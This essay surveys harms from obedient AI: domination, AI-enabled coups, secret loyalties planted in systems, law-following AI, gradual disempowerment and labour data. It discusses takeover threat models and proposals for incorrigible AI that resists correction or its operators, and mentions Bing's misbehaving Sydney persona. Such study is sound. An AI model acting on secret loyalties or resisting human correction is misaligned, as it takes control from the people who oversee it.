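Republicans say that a powerful person's self-restraint, however sincere, does not make the people under their power free. Simpson thinks this makes freedom impossible. He imagines a slave with three benevolent masters, any two of whom could control him together, though none could alone. The slave does as he likes only because at least two of them haven't changed their minds, so by republican standards he is unfree. Simpson then imagines a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of the Indian caste system, drawing water from a village well after everyone in the village has sincerely rejected caste. Only the villagers' convictions now protect him, and by republican standards convictions can't make him free.

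The same is true of anyone in any society, since other people could always combine against them. The state can't remove this threat. Citizens have to be able to resist their government, or it will dominate them, but a public strong enough to do that could also crush any single person. Niko Kolodny makes a similar objection in his 2023 book *The Pecking Order*. If he and Simpson are right, the neighbour's complaint about the assistant is much weaker, because the neighbour was already unfree before anyone built it.

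Lovett and Pettit answer with the example of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people living nearby could attack her successfully together, but none could do it alone. Even if two of them want to, they can't act together unless each knows that the other wants to and both know of a plan, such as a time and place to meet. Finding out is dangerous, since anyone who suggests it to the wrong person exposes himself. Until those conditions hold, the two men might become a threat, but they can't yet attack her. By contrast, the white customers in a café in the American South in the early twentieth century all knew that if one of them told a Black customer to leave, the rest would back him up, so they dominated that customer even if nobody said a word.

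Pettit's newer paper distinguishes what is possible *for* an agent from the mere possibility *that* an agent with some power might appear, and counts only the first as domination. Kolodny objects that ignorance is hardly an external check, and that people who could combine are likely to find out that they can. Pettit grants that they may, but replies that this shows only that domination is likely to arise, not that it already exists. The distinction is a rather fine one for the slave with three benevolent masters, since two of them could quickly agree to combine, and Lovett and Pettit admit that he may have good reason to be afraid.

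It makes a bigger difference with AI. The jogger's would-be attackers have to find each other and agree, which protects her. The owner of a perfectly obedient and very capable AI assistant doesn't need accomplices. On Lovett and Pettit's account, that need is most of what protects ordinary people from domination by those around them. The owner's power is plainly of the "possible for" kind, even if the power of Simpson's café customers is not.

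A lone strong person is a harder case for republicans. *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (Icardi, 2025) discusses Matthew Kramer's gentle giant, who could interfere with an entire community but has no wish to and moves to a nearby hill. Many republicans accept that he dominates the community. Others find this absurd, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes a wider worry about "cheap domination": if every strong or persuasive person dominates their neighbours, the word no longer picks out an injustice. To avoid this, Marilyn Friedman would count only actual or attempted interference as domination. But then a woman who avoids her husband's violence by constantly humouring him is not dominated, which seems worse than cheap domination.

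Other remedies depend on the society around the two people. On Dorothea Gädeke's account, a mugger who catches you alone has only opportunistic power, which vanishes when somebody turns up. He dominates you only if his power rests on something lasting in the social order, as a man's power over a woman does in a sexist society. Kolodny replaces domination with inferiority, which requires a real relationship between individual people and somebody to register the difference in power, for example when the stronger person uses it or the weaker one submits.

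These views differ on the secret assistant, whose owner is much like the gentle giant. Only Pettit's version clearly implies that strangers on the other side of the world have a complaint. Kolodny would find no inferiority there, because the strangers and the owner have nothing to do with each other. If the neighbours find out about the assistant and start bringing cakes to win the owner's favour, all of these philosophers have something to object to. The republican case is therefore much stronger against known power than against secret power, although its most distinctive claim is that secrecy makes no difference.

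Pettit writes, quoting Thomas Hobbes, that being believed to have power is a form of real power. Suppose there is a false rumour that the owner can read everyone's messages, and the owner hears about it. The owner can now make threats that people will believe, and a credible threat is interference on Pettit's definition. This power is more fragile than an actual ability to read messages, since a single failed threat might end it.

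### Why the luck might run out

The philosopher Simon Friederich makes the other argument. He uses "aligned" to mean only intent-aligned, and he writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to be superior to human intelligence in nearly every respect. An aligned AGI would give its operators enormous power. Friederich thinks somebody would almost certainly abuse that power catastrophically in the end, even if its first operators used it to fight poverty and climate change. Power might corrupt them, or other people might replace them.

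Friederich describes three kinds of catastrophe. In the military kind, an operator uses the AI as a weapon, perhaps to trick or displace the people who control nuclear arsenals. In the totalitarian kind, a dictator uses it to remove every remaining threat to the regime, from protesters to foreign armies, and conceivably even to delay their own death. In the third kind, a dictator lets the AI handle more and more challenges unsupervised because it is convenient, and eventually loses control of it, so the AI does not stay aligned. Friederich calls each scenario extremely speculative, but he thinks some lasting abuse on a global scale will probably happen eventually.

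Friederich borrows Bostrom's distinction between transition risks, which come from passing from one condition to another and end once the passage is over, and state risks, which last as long as a condition does. He holds that misaligned AGI is mainly a transition risk, because the danger drops to almost nothing once people know how to align such systems and do so. He considers aligned AGI mainly a state risk, because the wrong person might be in charge in any year that it exists.

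Small yearly risks do add up. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of catastrophic abuse in every year that has not already seen one. The figure is only for illustration. The chance of getting through a century is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of catastrophe is about 63 per cent. After five centuries it is over 99 per cent. But the result depends heavily on what happens to the yearly figure:

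| Yearly chance of catastrophic abuse | Within 100 years | In the very long run |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 per cent | 63 per cent | Certain |
| 1 in 100, then 1 in 101, then 1 in 102, and so on | 50 per cent | Certain |
| 1 per cent in the first decade, halving every decade | 18 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Equally likely to be always 1 per cent or always zero | 32 per cent | 50 per cent |

Catastrophe is certain in the long run only if the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit. In the second row it does, even though the risk falls every year. If the risk halves every decade, the sum never exceeds about 20 per cent, and almost all of the danger comes in the first few decades.

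Friederich's argument therefore has to assume that people don't get better at preventing abuse fast enough, not only that the risk never reaches zero. People may improve, since constitutions and inspection regimes have sometimes become stronger with practice. But an operator who already has overwhelming power can dismantle the institutions that would otherwise improve, and people may not get a second attempt after a catastrophic failure. The last row also matters, because if we don't know whether the institutions around the AI are secure, a long peaceful period is some evidence that they are, and a constant 1 per cent would overstate the danger.

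People sometimes point to the atom bomb, which no government has used in war since 1945. That record is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of safety, because a constant risk of 1 per cent a year would still leave a 44 per cent chance of 81 years without a nuclear attack.

Even if Friederich is right, the harm he predicts would be misuse, because the AI would have done nothing to anyone until an operator gave the order. But his argument implies that this danger remains for as long as the AI exists, even if it is perfectly aligned.

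### Seizing power without accomplices

A 2025 report on AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, explains how the abuse might happen. People who seize power have always needed help from others, who can refuse. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Someone with enough capable AI systems would need far fewer soldiers, officials and engineers, and the AI systems wouldn't desert.

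The report describes three ways this could go wrong. A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal to that person rather than to the institution. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that a government or army then adopts in good faith. Or a few people could have sole access to capabilities useful for a coup, such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

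An AI system with a secret loyalty may be perfectly aligned with whoever planted that loyalty, even though it is misaligned with the army that buys it. The person giving it orders each day is mistaken about who the operator is.

The essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (2026), by Dickens, generalises this worry. Dickens argues that liberal democracy depends on a rough balance of power, which keeps any single bad actor from doing too much damage, and that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would end that balance even if it were aligned. Dickens imagines that DARPA, the American military research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the project decides to take over. If the president sends the army to capture the data centres, the AI defeats the army. If Congress demands control of the system, the agency refuses. Citizens then have only the freedoms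 that whoever controls the AI chooses to allow.

That last step repeats the argument about the kindly master, and it holds even if the head of the project never uses the power. The prediction of totalitarianism needs more support. In the discussion under the essay, one commenter replied that seizing power isn't part of DARPA's culture and that other parts of the government would notice and step in first. The commenter added that Robert Oppenheimer didn't take over the country with the atom bomb, and that Anthropic's Glasswing project set out to fix software vulnerabilities, not to exploit them. These are fair points about the people most likely to be in charge at the beginning, but they do little to answer Friederich, who is concerned about their successors. Oppenheimer also had no army that would have obeyed him. The same commenter worries about what even a lawful outcome would mean abroad,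 since more than 95 per cent of the world's people are not American and would have no vote on what an American superintelligence does.

(People might also lose their influence without anybody seizing it, but that would need a different explanation.)

### Rivals and rules

One remedy is to have several operators keep each other in check, but this helps only if they can stop one another. If five operators each have a 1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophic abuse, and any of them can cause it alone, the combined risk is nearly 5 per cent a year. If the other four can reliably block an attack, the combined risk could be far below 1 per cent. Friederich is pessimistic because hostile use of AGI could be covert and easy to deny, whereas nuclear deterrence, though fragile, benefits from a clear line that everyone can see a country cross. Having rival operators also does little to protect the people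 who live under any one of them.

On the republican view, equal power may not bring freedom either. Andreas Schmidt, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, imagines two equally fast gunslingers with no law to restrain them. Each can kill the other at will, so Schmidt says they dominate each other. Some philosophers reply that they don't, because domination requires inequality. Whichever side is right about the word, people probably wouldn't feel secure on a street where every household owned an assistant that could enter any home.

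Dickens thinks that wide distribution could work if, at each stage of development, many people control AI and the newest system can't overpower all the copies of the previous one. Both conditions require slow progress, but leading AI companies are trying to move quickly. The best systems also need supercomputers, and distributing them more widely makes other kinds of misuse easier. Dickens doubts that wide distribution would be worth it.

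Another remedy is to restrict access by law. A country might allow only elected leaders to use the most powerful systems, for approved purposes, and require them to hand over control when they leave office. Democracies already treat weapons and secret information in roughly this way. But Friederich argues that an intent-aligned AI would not resist a leader who ignored the rules. He compares it to a police force that puts the leader's wishes above the law. Other people would have to enforce the rules, and the AI could help the leader defeat them. Access rules may well reduce the risk while the leader still depends on human officials, but the rules become weaker as the AI takes over the officials' work.

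Friederich also considers a ban on AGI, which would remove the power. But he thinks that the banned research would be hard to define precisely, that enforcement would be intrusive, and that the ban would not stop developers in other countries.

### AIs that can refuse

The remaining proposals build the check into the AI itself. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws, because agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts could also commit the crimes people already commit with computers. A shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), argues that a government should check that its agents will obey the law "even when instructed not to" before it entrusts them with public power.

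This would restore something like the soldier who won't storm the parliament. It also answers the republican objection better than access rules do. If the assistant refuses to break into bank accounts whoever asks, its owner no longer has the capacity to interfere with the neighbour in that way, and the neighbour doesn't have to rely on the owner's good character. But the assistant is then no longer perfectly intent-aligned, because it won't try to do some things its operator wants. One could still call it perfectly intent-aligned by saying that its true operator is the state acting under its constitution, but the disagreement would then be about who speaks for the state, which is what people fight over in a coup.

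The proposal also has limits. O'Keefe's earlier post *Law-Following AI 1* would have AI systems follow some defined set of rules, not every law, so somebody has to choose the set. And a law-following AI is only as good as the law. The German parliament voted Hitler dictatorial powers in March 1933, with stormtroopers in the building, and an AI that deferred to enacted law might have served the new regime faithfully. One commenter on Dickens's essay suggests that a superintelligence could achieve any political result without breaking the law, by manipulating public opinion. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), O'Keefe and a large group of legal scholars and other researchers use the fairly cautious phrase "plausibly desirable" for such systems.

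*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the legal basis for giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons, and whether law-following AI is technically feasible. The technical doubts matter less here than usual, because anyone who could make an AI perfectly faithful to one person's intentions could probably make much progress towards making it faithful to a legal code, although statutes are vague and often conflict. The harder problem is getting powerful operators to accept a system that will sometimes refuse them.

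Friederich goes further and proposes that liberal democracies that allow AGI at all should develop it as an "intergenerational social project", with systems that are not intent-aligned with anyone. These systems would support human welfare and rights while resisting any individual who tried to take them over, and people would live with them in a kind of symbiosis. He models them on institutions such as universities, whose own norms make it harder for powerful people to use them for private ends, and constitutional courts, which limit what governments may do. He accepts that such systems might acquire odd preferences as a by-product, perhaps about whether people should live in big cities, and that people would have to accommodate some of these preferences.

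An assistant that refuses to help with a coup leaves its owner no worse off than someone without an assistant, but an AI that actively defends the constitution needs power of its own, and that power can't be too easy to switch off. Dickens points out that an AI that protects democracy has to be incorrigible in that respect, meaning that people cannot correct it, so a mistake in its design would be permanent. It might also prevent a better form of government from replacing today's. One commenter suggests ordering an obedient AI to design the incorrigible one. Another replies that the difficulty would remain, since people would then have to trust the designer.

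Sparrow's objection also applies here. If citizens can't overrule or remove the guardian, then on his account it is their master, however well it behaves. If they can, perhaps a determined group of them can too, and the risk Friederich describes returns. Friederich admits that aiming for symbiosis makes sense only if the danger from concentrated power is greater than the danger of getting an unaligned AI's goals wrong. He also thinks the choice may be hard to put off, because copies of the first aligned systems could spread quickly and their operators would have little reason to give them up.

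## The view that many obedient AIs can leave everyone worse off

People could also lose their influence without anybody seizing it. Many operators, none of them cruel or ambitious, might each use an obedient AI for an ordinary purpose, such as cutting costs, and the combined result might be bad for all of them.

### Ten firms

Suppose ten firms sell to the same town, and each can save £3 million a year by replacing its staff with a perfectly intent-aligned AI. But the staff are also customers. When one firm replaces its staff, they lose their wages and spend less everywhere, which costs each of the ten firms, including their former employer, £1 million a year.

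A firm that replaces its staff gains 3 and loses 1, so it is 2 better off than if it had kept them, whatever the other nine firms do. All ten therefore replace their staff. Each firm gains 3 from its own decision but loses 10 from the ten decisions combined, which leaves it at minus 7.

| Firms that replace their staff | Result for each firm that replaces | Result for each firm that doesn't | All ten firms together |
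|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2 | −1 | −7 |
| 4 | −1 | −4 | −28 |
| 9 | −6 | −9 | −63 |
| 10 | −7 | – | −70 |

Every AI has done what its operator wanted, and no manager has miscalculated. A firm that rehired its staff would fall from minus 7 to minus 9. The outcome is a structural harm under the Google DeepMind definition, because no single firm could have prevented it. Aligning every AI doesn't prevent the harm in this case, though the definition left open whether it would prevent such harms in general.

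Whether the firms end up worse off depends on how many there are. When all of them replace their staff, each ends at 3 minus the number of firms, so two firms would each gain 1, while four would each lose 1 despite saving money on staff. A single owner of all ten would keep the staff, because each replacement costs the group 7. Spreading AI among several operators therefore contributes to the harm here, although it looked like a partial remedy for concentrated power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* describes an economic model with a similar threshold. In the model, AI developers divide their resources between speed and safety, and above a critical market size they race to build AGI even though reaching it has negative expected value for them.

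The figures for the ten firms are invented, and different figures can leave every firm better off. If replacing staff saved 12 instead of 3, each firm would end at plus 2. The table leaves out the staff, who might be worse off either way. Much of the argument about AI and work is over which set of figures is closer to the truth.

### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the argument for society as a whole. They think economies, cultures and governments serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without people's work, taxes, attention and consent. No society has ever been without this need for people, so it is easy to overlook how much depends on it. If AI can do what people do, only better or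 more cheaply, the need goes away, and voting and shopping may not be enough to keep these institutions serving people. Kulveit and colleagues call the resulting loss of influence gradual disempowerment, and think it could become permanent and even end in human extinction without any AI plotting against anyone.

In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending now makes up about 70 per cent. People in rich countries can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and customers have earned enough to pay them. If AI does the work, the money goes to whoever owns the AI, and businesses will cater to those owners instead. Other people might still live comfortably on shares or state payments, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In a worse scenario, businesses run by AI outbid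 these people for land and energy, and necessities become unaffordable even though total output is growing.

Culture is the hardest part of the argument to assess. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as things that spread from person to person, some useful and some closer to parasites. A movement that ruins its followers eventually runs out of them, which has always limited the damage. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat most of what circulates, a destructive ideology might persist without human followers. People may also turn to AI friends and therapists, which are patient and always available. Each choice may be good for the person who makes it, but together these choices could leave people with less influence over how their culture develops.

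The evidence for this part is thin. Kulveit and colleagues point to "Sydney", an erratic personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users published their conversations with it, which became training data, and later models from other companies imitated Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the harm was small. The episode shows how a pattern can spread between AI systems, but it is weak evidence about obedient AIs because Sydney was misbehaving.

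Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. They built schools partly because they wanted skilled workers and capable recruits, and Kulveit and colleagues credit this investment with helping South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. Officials may adopt AI only to improve services, such as by shortening queues at the tax office, but a government that runs on AI and taxes AI companies needs its citizens much less. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. Citizens would be voting on decisions that hardly anybody in government fully understood.

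These institutions may keep each other in check, since voters can elect a government that taxes AI companies or protects human artists, but companies can also influence voters and governments. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both the law and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people would have similar reasons to try to do the same.

A remedy for people's economic losses can also weaken them politically. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. People can buy things again, but they now depend on the state for money. The state no longer depends on them, so it loses little by ignoring them, and it can threaten to stop the payments. This is a good reason not to rely on redistribution alone, but it doesn't show that redistribution would fail. A public that still had real votes could write the payments into the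 constitution.

Some of the darker scenarios in *Gradual Disempowerment* could not happen if AIs were perfectly aligned, such as AI systems that effectively own themselves, or an economy devoted to vast calculations that serve no human purpose. A perfectly intent-aligned AI spends its operator's money on what the operator wants, so most economic activity would still serve somebody, but it might serve very few people.

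### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that powerful organisations treat ordinary people well because people generate taxes and profits or can threaten those organisations' hold on power. A state funded by oil needs its people's money much less, so it has little reason to educate them or help them start businesses. Drago and Laine expect AI that replaces workers to have the same effect on governments and companies everywhere. The effect might be stronger with AI, because AI doesn't run out as oil does, and because even an oil state needs people in its army and ministries.

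A common objection is that people will always want humans to do some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine respond that parents may still prefer human teachers, but the people with the money would no longer have an economic reason to fund schools.

Oil states vary widely, however. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had autocrats who took power in the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine quote, explain such differences partly by the threat of revolt, which led some rulers to buy off their populations with welfare. Norway, a democracy that had a capable civil service before it found oil, has saved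 more than $300,000 per citizen.

So easy revenue weakens one reason for looking after people, but rulers may have others. Drago and Laine accept that strong institutions can break the curse, though they doubt that threats of revolt will work against a state with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. In the online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, one reader objected that Norway and the Congo, another of their examples, differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions explain Norway's success. That objection is fair, and it makes Norway less reassuring and the Congo less of a warning.

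The analogy also has a weakness. Oil stays in the ground until its owner pumps it out, whereas the owner of an AI has competitors trying to build a better or cheaper one. Competition could push down the price of AI until its makers earn modest profits and most of the benefit goes to the businesses and people who use it. That would help people with money to spend, but it wouldn't restore the wages of someone replaced by cheap AI.

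Drago and Laine's account requires only that AIs faithfully serve their owners, so it fits perfect alignment more easily than Kulveit and colleagues' darkest scenarios do. But the owners may do very well, at least for a time. In that case most people end up worse off, whereas all ten firms did.

### A process that nobody steers

In a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch explains why it can be hard to stop such a process by correcting one participant. He compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep walking and that friend catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. To keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than that friend's alone.

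Critch's main example is a story about a "production web". Companies buy software that helps managers make decisions, and it soon does most of the managing. Companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated ones begin to trade mainly with each other, too fast for banks or regulators to follow. They replace their workers, who receive generous retirement packages, and sell people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they are harming anyone. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

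Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to avoid falling behind. The ending hardly changes because competition rewards whoever produces faster in each version, so it makes little difference which company or profession takes the next step. He concludes that people should try to reduce the competitive pressure as well as improve each AI system.

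His story isn't a case of perfect alignment, because the companies' real objectives are opaque products of training, and people discover too late that these objectives conflict with human survival. An aligned AI manager would presumably warn its board long before the oxygen ran low.

But the story can be partly repaired. Suppose that every AI manager is perfectly aligned and consults its board before each big decision. The meetings slow the company down, so one board tells its AI to stop asking, and other boards have to do the same to keep up. The AIs obey. Each board would prefer that all of them slow down, but none wants to be the only slow one, which is the same problem the ten firms had. This makes a loss of control believable, but it falls far short of showing that people would run out of oxygen, since the shareholders need oxygen too.

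### Votes, property and wages

People can keep their rights after others stop needing their work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they vote and own property, and governments try not to anger them. If most people owned shares in AI companies, they could live on the dividends and still decide, as consumers, what those companies produced.

Kulveit and colleagues reply with an argument by Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owning something valuable doesn't guarantee influence when the rest of the economy is growing quickly. But the aristocrats' decline took generations and left many of them comfortable, so it is much better evidence that people could lose relative influence than that they could become destitute. The pensioners are an imperfect precedent too, because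 they live in societies where other people still work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Nobody has yet seen what happens to voting rights when almost everyone is in the pensioners' position.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a future in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He treats this as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks AI might also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

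The historical objection is that people have wrongly predicted the end of work before. Earlier machines destroyed particular jobs, but people moved to new ones and real wages rose. In the example of the ten firms, the savings turned out to be closer to 12 than to 3. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over only narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still decided which sums were worth doing. AI can increasingly do both. If people no longer have an advantage in any kind of work, the old pattern is a poor guide to what will happen.

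They also include a simple model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first as AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. This makes the long-run claim hard to test, because rising wages would fit both the optimistic history and the early years of this model.

### What the employment figures show

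*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on jobs. It uses monthly payroll records from ADP, an American payroll company, for a fixed group of firms with 3.5 to 5 million employees in total. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, and compares the most exposed two-fifths with the rest.

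Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. Their employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81), up from a gap of 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms are mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

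Overall employment rose by about 6 per cent across the sample, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses and stress that they haven't shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it opened before ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms.

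Other studies make the picture less clear:

- Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, used 154 million employment records from 41 countries to compare foreign affiliates of companies that had adopted AI with similar affiliates of other companies. The share of junior staff fell, but mainly because the affiliates employed more senior people.
- Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees.
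- In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Total employment at firms that used AI intensively was not significantly different from that at other firms.
- In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard concluded that AI adoption was not the main cause of falling early-career employment, according to the review *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026).
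- In a German survey, ifo Institut's *Jeder dritte Personalverantwortliche stellt aktuell keine Berufseinsteigenden mehr ein* (2026), 29 per cent of personnel managers said they were not hiring any entry-level staff, but only 4 per cent of those gave AI and automation as a reason.

The reassuring results do not prove that generative AI has had no effect on jobs. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) point out that American workers used generative AI for only 4.1 to 6.3 per cent of their working hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of their hours. They re-estimated two studies that had found no clear effect. In both, the margin of error was wide enough to include the extreme case in which all the time saved turned into lost jobs. They also note that young workers in the industries now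 most exposed to AI fell behind in a similar way around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, which is a reason to doubt the alarming results.

Together, the studies make it likely that something has gone wrong for young people entering exposed occupations in several countries, and fairly plausible that AI is part of the cause. They can't show whether employers will eventually stop needing most people, because an economy in which AI takes up about a twentieth of working hours is a poor guide to one in which it does nearly everything. A lasting fall in labour's share of national income would be a better sign, as would a change in where governments get their money, which Drago and Laine suggest watching for. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's.

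The fall in junior hiring could also be a small version of the ten firms' problem. A firm can save the expense of training beginners by giving their work to an AI and hiring experienced people from its competitors later. If every firm does this, there will eventually be few experienced people to hire. The payroll data don't show that this is happening, but they are consistent with its early years.

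### Does anybody have to adopt it?

All these arguments depend on people adopting AI. A system that could do every job in town has no effect on the ten firms while it is unused, and the assistant that can enter any computer replaces at most one secretary.

One partial exception is harm that comes before adoption. Kulveit and colleagues observe that people stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. A student might give up on becoming a translator, and a firm might close its training scheme, before any AI could do the work well. This harm still depends on people expecting others to adopt AI.

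Anyone who blames the capability itself therefore has to show that people are practically forced to adopt it, because if they could reasonably refuse, the harm comes from their choice. Kulveit and colleagues think that firms and governments that insist on human control will lose out to those that don't. They cite an argument by MacInnes and colleagues that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

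That seems too strong as a general rule. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and is still independent, though it has had powerful allies. In 1833, Britain banned most textile mills from employing children under nine. A single mill owner who gave up child labour might have lost business to the others, but the law applied to all of them. Similarly, a tax of more than 2 on each replacement would make all ten firms keep their staff, and each would end at zero instead of minus 7.

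Without such a law, a voluntary agreement is fragile. If four of the ten firms agreed to keep their staff while the other six replaced theirs, each of the four would end at minus 6, which is slightly better than minus 7. But the six outsiders would end at only minus 3, and any member that left the agreement would improve its own result to minus 4. (Perfectly aligned AIs might help the firms negotiate something better.)

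The pressure to adopt AI also depends on how large an advantage it gives. Customers may pay 5 per cent more to deal with a company that employs people, but few would pay ten times as much. The argument that adoption is compulsory is strongest for rival states, which have no government above them to impose the tax. Kulveit and colleagues worry that if some countries hold back, the most powerful economies will be the ones whose people have the least influence. Countries could agree to hold back together and inspect each other, as they have done with some weapons, but each would be giving up much more because AI is useful for far more kinds of work than a missile.

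## The view that harm lies in users and institutions

If AI changes a society only when people adopt it, perhaps the AI is the wrong thing to blame. Two easily confused views lead to that conclusion. Defenders of the view that technology is neutral hold that a tool has abilities but no values, so only what people do with it can be good or bad. Defenders of the social construction of technology doubt that a tool has a fixed character, and think that social groups settle what it is, how it works and what it does to people.

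### "Guns don't kill, people kill"

Many people find it obvious that technology is neutral. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry's example of GPS, which engineers invented to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas. Philosophers rarely defend this view at length, but Joseph Pitt did in "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014).

Pitt defines a value as an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates people to act. If a bridge contained values, he argues, we should be able to find them by examining it. The blueprint of an overpass shows its height and the depth of its roadbed, but nothing marks the height as a human value and the depth as mere engineering. The finished bridge is only stone and pavement. Pitt also asks whose values an artifact would contain. The football stadium at Virginia Tech may mean prestige to the university's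 president and a step towards a professional career to a player.

Pitt accepts that engineers make value judgements. Someone who chooses a cheaper way to cast a concrete ceiling, for example, has to decide how much evidence of its safety is enough. But people make such judgements in all their decisions, so he thinks it is trivial to call technology value-laden for that reason. He also worries that blaming machines lets people escape responsibility for how they use them.

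The argument suits a perfectly intent-aligned AI rather well, since the operator seems to be the only one left to blame.

Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, replies that some artifacts serve few purposes except harmful ones. He cites the furnaces in the Nazi death camps, which the philosopher Eric Katz studied. They had extra chambers to burn bodies faster, and they did not keep the ashes of different people apart, because no families would come to bury them. Miller holds that an artifact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, if certain physical features are necessary to perform that function effectively, and if nothing else would reasonably justify those features. The furnaces meet all three conditions, unlike a kitchen knife.

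One good example is enough to refute Pitt's claim that artifacts *cannot* embody values. Heyndels rejects parts of Miller's argument but agrees that Pitt is wrong. Pitt searches the bridge for values as if it were just a physical object. But people make artifacts to do something, and nobody can say what a furnace is without mentioning what it is for. Investigators can discover an artifact's functions, including harmful ones that nobody intended.

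Pitt could still say that the evil of the furnaces lay entirely in the people who ordered and used them. Miller's other example, the New York subway, is harder to explain this way. Its builders put in staircases, narrow platforms and few lifts, and making the whole system accessible now would mean digging up much of it. The managers may sincerely want to welcome wheelchair users, but the stairs still keep them out, so the harm continues even though no present user intends it.

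None of this shows that the assistant that can enter any computer harms people while its owner uses it only to write letters. Its ability to break in has reasonable uses, such as testing a hospital's defences, so by Miller's test it doesn't embody a bad value. Even an artifact that does embody one may not have harmed anyone yet. An unlit furnace has burned nobody, though there may be a very strong reason not to build it. Miller accepts that a gun adrift in outer space is neutral, because nobody can use it. On Pitt's view, then, the assistant is harmless until somebody gives it a harmful order, and if a hospital delays an operation because it fears the assistant, the hospital made that choice. That seems a little unfair to the hospital, which may have had no better option.

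### How the bicycle got its shape

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) borrowed their approach from the sociology of science, where some sociologists had argued that we should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. On this view, a historian shouldn't say that physicists accepted X-rays because they are real but believed in N-rays, a supposed discovery of 1903, because of social pressure. Pinch and Bijker treat machines similarly. They argue that saying a design worked doesn't explain why it succeeded, since people had to agree on what counted as working.

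Their main example is the bicycle. In the 1870s the usual model was the Ordinary, or penny-farthing, whose rider sat high above a huge front wheel. The method starts by identifying the relevant social groups, which *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* defines as those that explicitly give the artifact a meaning. For the Ordinary, these groups included manufacturers, athletic young riders, women cyclists and people who hated cycling.

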